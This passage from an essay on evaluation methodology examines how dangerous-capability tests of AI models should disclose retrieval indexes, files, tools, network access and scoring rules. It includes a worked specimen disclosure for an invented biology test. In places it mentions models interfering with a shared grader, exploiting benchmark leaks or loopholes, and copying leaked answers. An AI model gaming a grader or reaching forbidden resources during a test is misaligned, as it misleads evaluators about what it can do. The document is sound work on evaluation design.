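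The international guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union. The guide deliberately overlaps with the US draft, from which it takes three principles: comparable results, conditions close to real use, and control of costs. It adds more specific advice on elicitation for independent evaluators who run existing tests.

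It distinguishes between comparability in how answers are scored and in how they are generated. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. How comparable the generation needs to be, including prompts and run-time settings, depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know which of two models responds better to a particular prompt must give that prompt to both, but finding out what each model can do may require a different prompt for each.

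The same reasoning applies to channels. Suppose an evaluator gives two models the yeast questions. If the evaluator wants to know which model makes better use of a particular textbook, both should have the same index and search limit. If the evaluator wants to estimate the most that an attacker could get from each model, one might need an index and the other a web search tool that its developer trained it to use. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the second doesn't show which model's weights contain more biology. In either case, the evaluator should apply the same scoring rule to answers that a model copied from a leak.

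Generation and scoring are harder to keep separate with agents. Using the same grader for two models doesn't make their scores comparable if one of them can interfere with it, as in SWE-Bench Pro's shared sandbox. The evaluator also has to prevent the models from accessing the grader's files.

NAAIMES excludes agent tests from its scope on the grounds that they raise further issues, including agent reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration. It refers evaluators to the US draft and a METR protocol for those issues, but notes that many of its own practices still apply to agent tests. The omission is reasonable for a guide to simpler tests but serious for dangerous-capability testing, because most channels are in sandboxes and scaffolds. An evaluator of a hacking agent therefore has to look for the relevant advice in an unfinished draft and several other documents.

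To prevent overfitting, NAAIMES suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. This practice also suits tests that use retrieval indexes. An evaluator who tries five indexes and reports the best score on the same questions has partly fitted the index to the test. This can make the index look more helpful than it is, even if no document contains an answer.

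When questions are scarce, the split leaves few for the final result. An evaluator with 100 questions might use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final result. A score near 50% on 24 questions has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, so writing extra practice questions may be better than using three-quarters of the test for exploration and tuning.

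### Who should specify the access?

If benchmark developers documented access and rules, as CAISI proposes, evaluators could use that specification to configure the test, write the prompt, and check transcripts. If the specification is public, other researchers can propose changes when somebody finds a new loophole. Such a document would have made the mismatch over internet access on SWE-bench Verified easy to avoid.

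CAISI has also begun to put the rules in clearly labeled blocks of the prompt, separate from hints and suggestions. If "try the configuration files" appears among the rules, neither the model nor someone reviewing the transcript can easily tell whether the model must, may or should do so.

A single specification per benchmark may not suit every company, because the designers of a cyber benchmark can't know which attacker a company is worried about or which tools its next product will have. If the benchmark is offline only, a company that follows it may fall short of the European minimums, and one that adds web search gets a score that can't be compared with others. Designers could avoid this by defining two or three named versions, such as one without a network, one with listed sites and one with saved web pages. A company could then report results for the version closest to its risk scenario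 and for the one most others use.

A specification also records only what should have been available, so no benchmark document could have revealed the setup mistake that left Irregular's test online. This is why CAISI asks evaluators to share transcripts where they can. When researchers discovered that SWE-bench Verified left later commits in its repositories, they could check published transcripts to see how the loophole had affected the leaderboard. Evaluators with private questions can share transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. Those who can't share any can still publish the configuration and explain how they checked for cheating.

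### What published results leave out

At present, even much simpler details are usually missing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that combines information on benchmarks, models and test runs. They based its fields on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who run or use evaluations, then applied it to about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

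To repeat a test, a reader needs at least the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum output length. For agent tests, Reuel and colleagues add the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one of the minimum fields | 96.5% |
| Results missing the output limit | 95.6% |
| Results missing the temperature | 93.9% |
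| Agent results missing the plan and limits | 100% |
| Benchmark documentation present, median | 10.7% |

The first four rows cover 50,461 results, each a combination of one model, one benchmark and one metric. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

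These figures describe a database, and actual reporting is probably somewhat better. Much of the data came from leaderboards and automatic converters, which could miss a setting that a company reported in the text of a system card. Figures of exactly 100% need particular caution, because the sources may have had no place to record the plan and limits. But details that readers must search a long document to find are of limited use for comparing thousands of results.

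The missing fields matter because results often disagree. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for, and some may come from differences in scaffolds, which can change scores considerably, as the harness studies found. Without the settings, a reader can't tell these explanations apart.

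None of the five minimum fields specifically covers the documents a model could search, the files it could change or the sites it could reach. An evaluator might mention these when describing the harness, but could also give only a product name, leaving them undisclosed even with every field filled in. For dangerous-capability tests, the minimum needs a separate entry for each of these channels.

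### Reading one scope statement

Research papers often describe their scope more carefully than leaderboards do, but still leave some details of access unclear. Jin and colleagues used the FUSE framework to measure knowledge and resistance to persuasion. FUSE lists its exclusions and describes two test modes.

The framework's exclusions include attacks that compromise a model's tools or software supply chain, and agents that work on their own for a long time. Readers can see from these exclusions which risks the scores don't cover, but a scope statement should also set out what the model may do, and the exclusions don't. If a model tampered with a software package during a test, that would fall outside the framework's threat model, but an evaluator couldn't infer from this whether to fail the run, discard it or count it.

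Jin and colleagues ran all their chemical and biological tests in the content-only mode, where the model takes part in a conversation without tools. The model therefore had no filesystem and could not make tool calls. The description doesn't mention a retrieval index, and there is no reason to think one was present. Outside text could still enter through the user, because the framework assumes an attacker who can add material to the context.

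The tool-enhanced mode gives the model two ways to run code, the ability to read and write files, and web search. The tools run inside an isolated sandbox with no connection to the outside internet. Jin and colleagues log every tool request along with the model's reasoning, so a reviewer with the logs could reconstruct what the model used. Their description of the mode does not specify which files the model started with or what persisted from one scenario to the next.

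Web search is harder to reconcile with the network rule. If the sandbox has no outside connection, a search that runs inside it can't reach the live web. The listed search tool might query a saved collection, run on a separate server, or fail. The description doesn't say where the searches go.

The difference between the modes also affects comparisons. Three models scored between 31.6 and 61.2 out of 100 for resistance to harmful requests in the cyber pilot, which used tools, and between 60.2 and 66.3 in the chemical and biological tests, which did not. These scores don't show that tools made the models less resistant, because the subject also differed, and the cyber tests had three fixed rounds of persuasion while the others had five that adapted to the model's replies. Jin and colleagues present the pilot as a check that the framework works in a second field, and its design supports no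 stronger conclusion.

### A specimen disclosure

A better disclosure can be short. The one below is for an invented test with 100 questions about failed yeast cultures. It describes tools using NIST's distinctions between tools that can only read and those with limited or full permission to write, and between trusted environments and untrusted resources such as the open internet.

| Item | Disclosure |
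|---|---|
| Claim tested | The model can find the cause of a failed culture when it has standard reference works. |
| Attacker and product | A person with general scientific training, a laptop and a university library. The planned product has document search and Python. |
| Index | One textbook and 1,200 journal articles, collected on June 1, 2026. Each search returns five passages. |
| Check for leaks | Software compared every passage with the reference answers. A person read the 300 closest matches and removed 6. |
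| Files | The question folder is read-only. The model can write to a notes folder, which the evaluator deletes after each attempt. Answers and grader are on another machine. |
| Tools | Index search (read-only) and Python (can write only to the notes folder). The developer's own web search is off. There are no helper models. |
| Network | No outside connections from the sandbox. Before and after the test, the evaluator tried to reach a public website, a package server and the grader, and every attempt failed. |
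| Rules in the prompt | "You may use the index, Python and the two folders. Do not try to reach anything else." |
| Limits | 20 minutes and 30 tool calls per question, with one attempt in each setting. |
| Elicitation | The evaluator chose the prompt and search settings on 50 other questions. |
| Out-of-scope success | Counts as a failure and appears separately. Two language models review every transcript, and a person checks what they flag. |
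| Paired runs | Each question runs once with the index and once without it. Everything else stays the same. |

The results might be as follows:

| | Correct without index | Wrong without index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with index | 38 | 27 | 65 |
| Wrong with index | 4 | 31 | 35 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The 35 answers marked wrong with the index include 2 out-of-scope successes, in which the model copied an explanation that the leak check had missed. A reader who counts these as correct can raise the score from 65 to 67.

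The index raised the score by 23 points. Publishing the paired results for each question makes this estimate more precise. Only the 31 questions on which the two runs disagreed affect the gain, and they give a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A reader who had only the two totals would have to treat the runs as independent, and the margin would be about 13 points.

The disclosure also shows what the evaluator didn't test. The attacker has a university library, which holds far more than 1,200 articles, and probably has the web, so the score with the index could be too low for that attacker. A reader concerned about this can ask for another run with saved web pages, and the European minimums would probably require something similar. The test also had no human participants, so the 23 points don't measure human uplift.

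A disclosure for a cyber test would need more detail in some rows. It should name the systems the model may attack, list any websites it can reach and state whether it may send data to them. It should also specify who watches the runs and when they will stop one. These entries would have exposed the gap in AISI's July instructions about internet use.

### What it costs

Paired runs double the number of attempts. In the yeast test, 200 attempts of up to 20 minutes each take at most 67 hours of computing, which an evaluator can spread over many machines. For a cyber exercise that takes an agent days, the second run could be expensive. The evaluator could then run the closed version on a random part of the test and accept a wider margin of error.

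Staff time may be harder to find, because people have to read the suspicious passages, try the blocked connections and check the flagged transcripts. The European Commission's chapter suggests that outside evaluators should normally get at least 20 business days, and an evaluator with less time will have to leave something out. NAAIMES treats what poorly funded evaluators should do first as an open question. Listing the index, files, tools and network rules is a sensible first step, since whoever configured the test already had to decide on them.

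Secrecy is a more serious limit, because full disclosure could help an attacker. A hazardous biology index would show which papers the evaluators found useful, and a complete cyber scaffold might be a working attack tool. Publishing the questions and answers would let later models train on them or find them by searching. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers could release solutions only on request, and Jin and colleagues keep their most sensitive prompts and outputs under controlled access.

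Evaluators can publish the type, size and date of an index while showing its contents only to approved reviewers. They can also publish a fingerprint of the files, a short code computed from them that changes if any file changes. A reviewer who later gets access can use it to confirm that the files are the ones used in the test. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the index contains test answers, so the reviewer still has to check for them.

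Under the European code, outside evaluators who need a company's confidential information must agree to protect it. The company may not store or analyze the evaluators' inputs to the model, or its outputs, without their permission. Without the second rule, a developer could collect an evaluator's private questions from its own servers, and the next model might learn the answers in training.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out the basic facts. A company can protect the design of its search software or the terms of a license for scientific papers and still report that the model had web search in one test and a fixed collection of papers in another.
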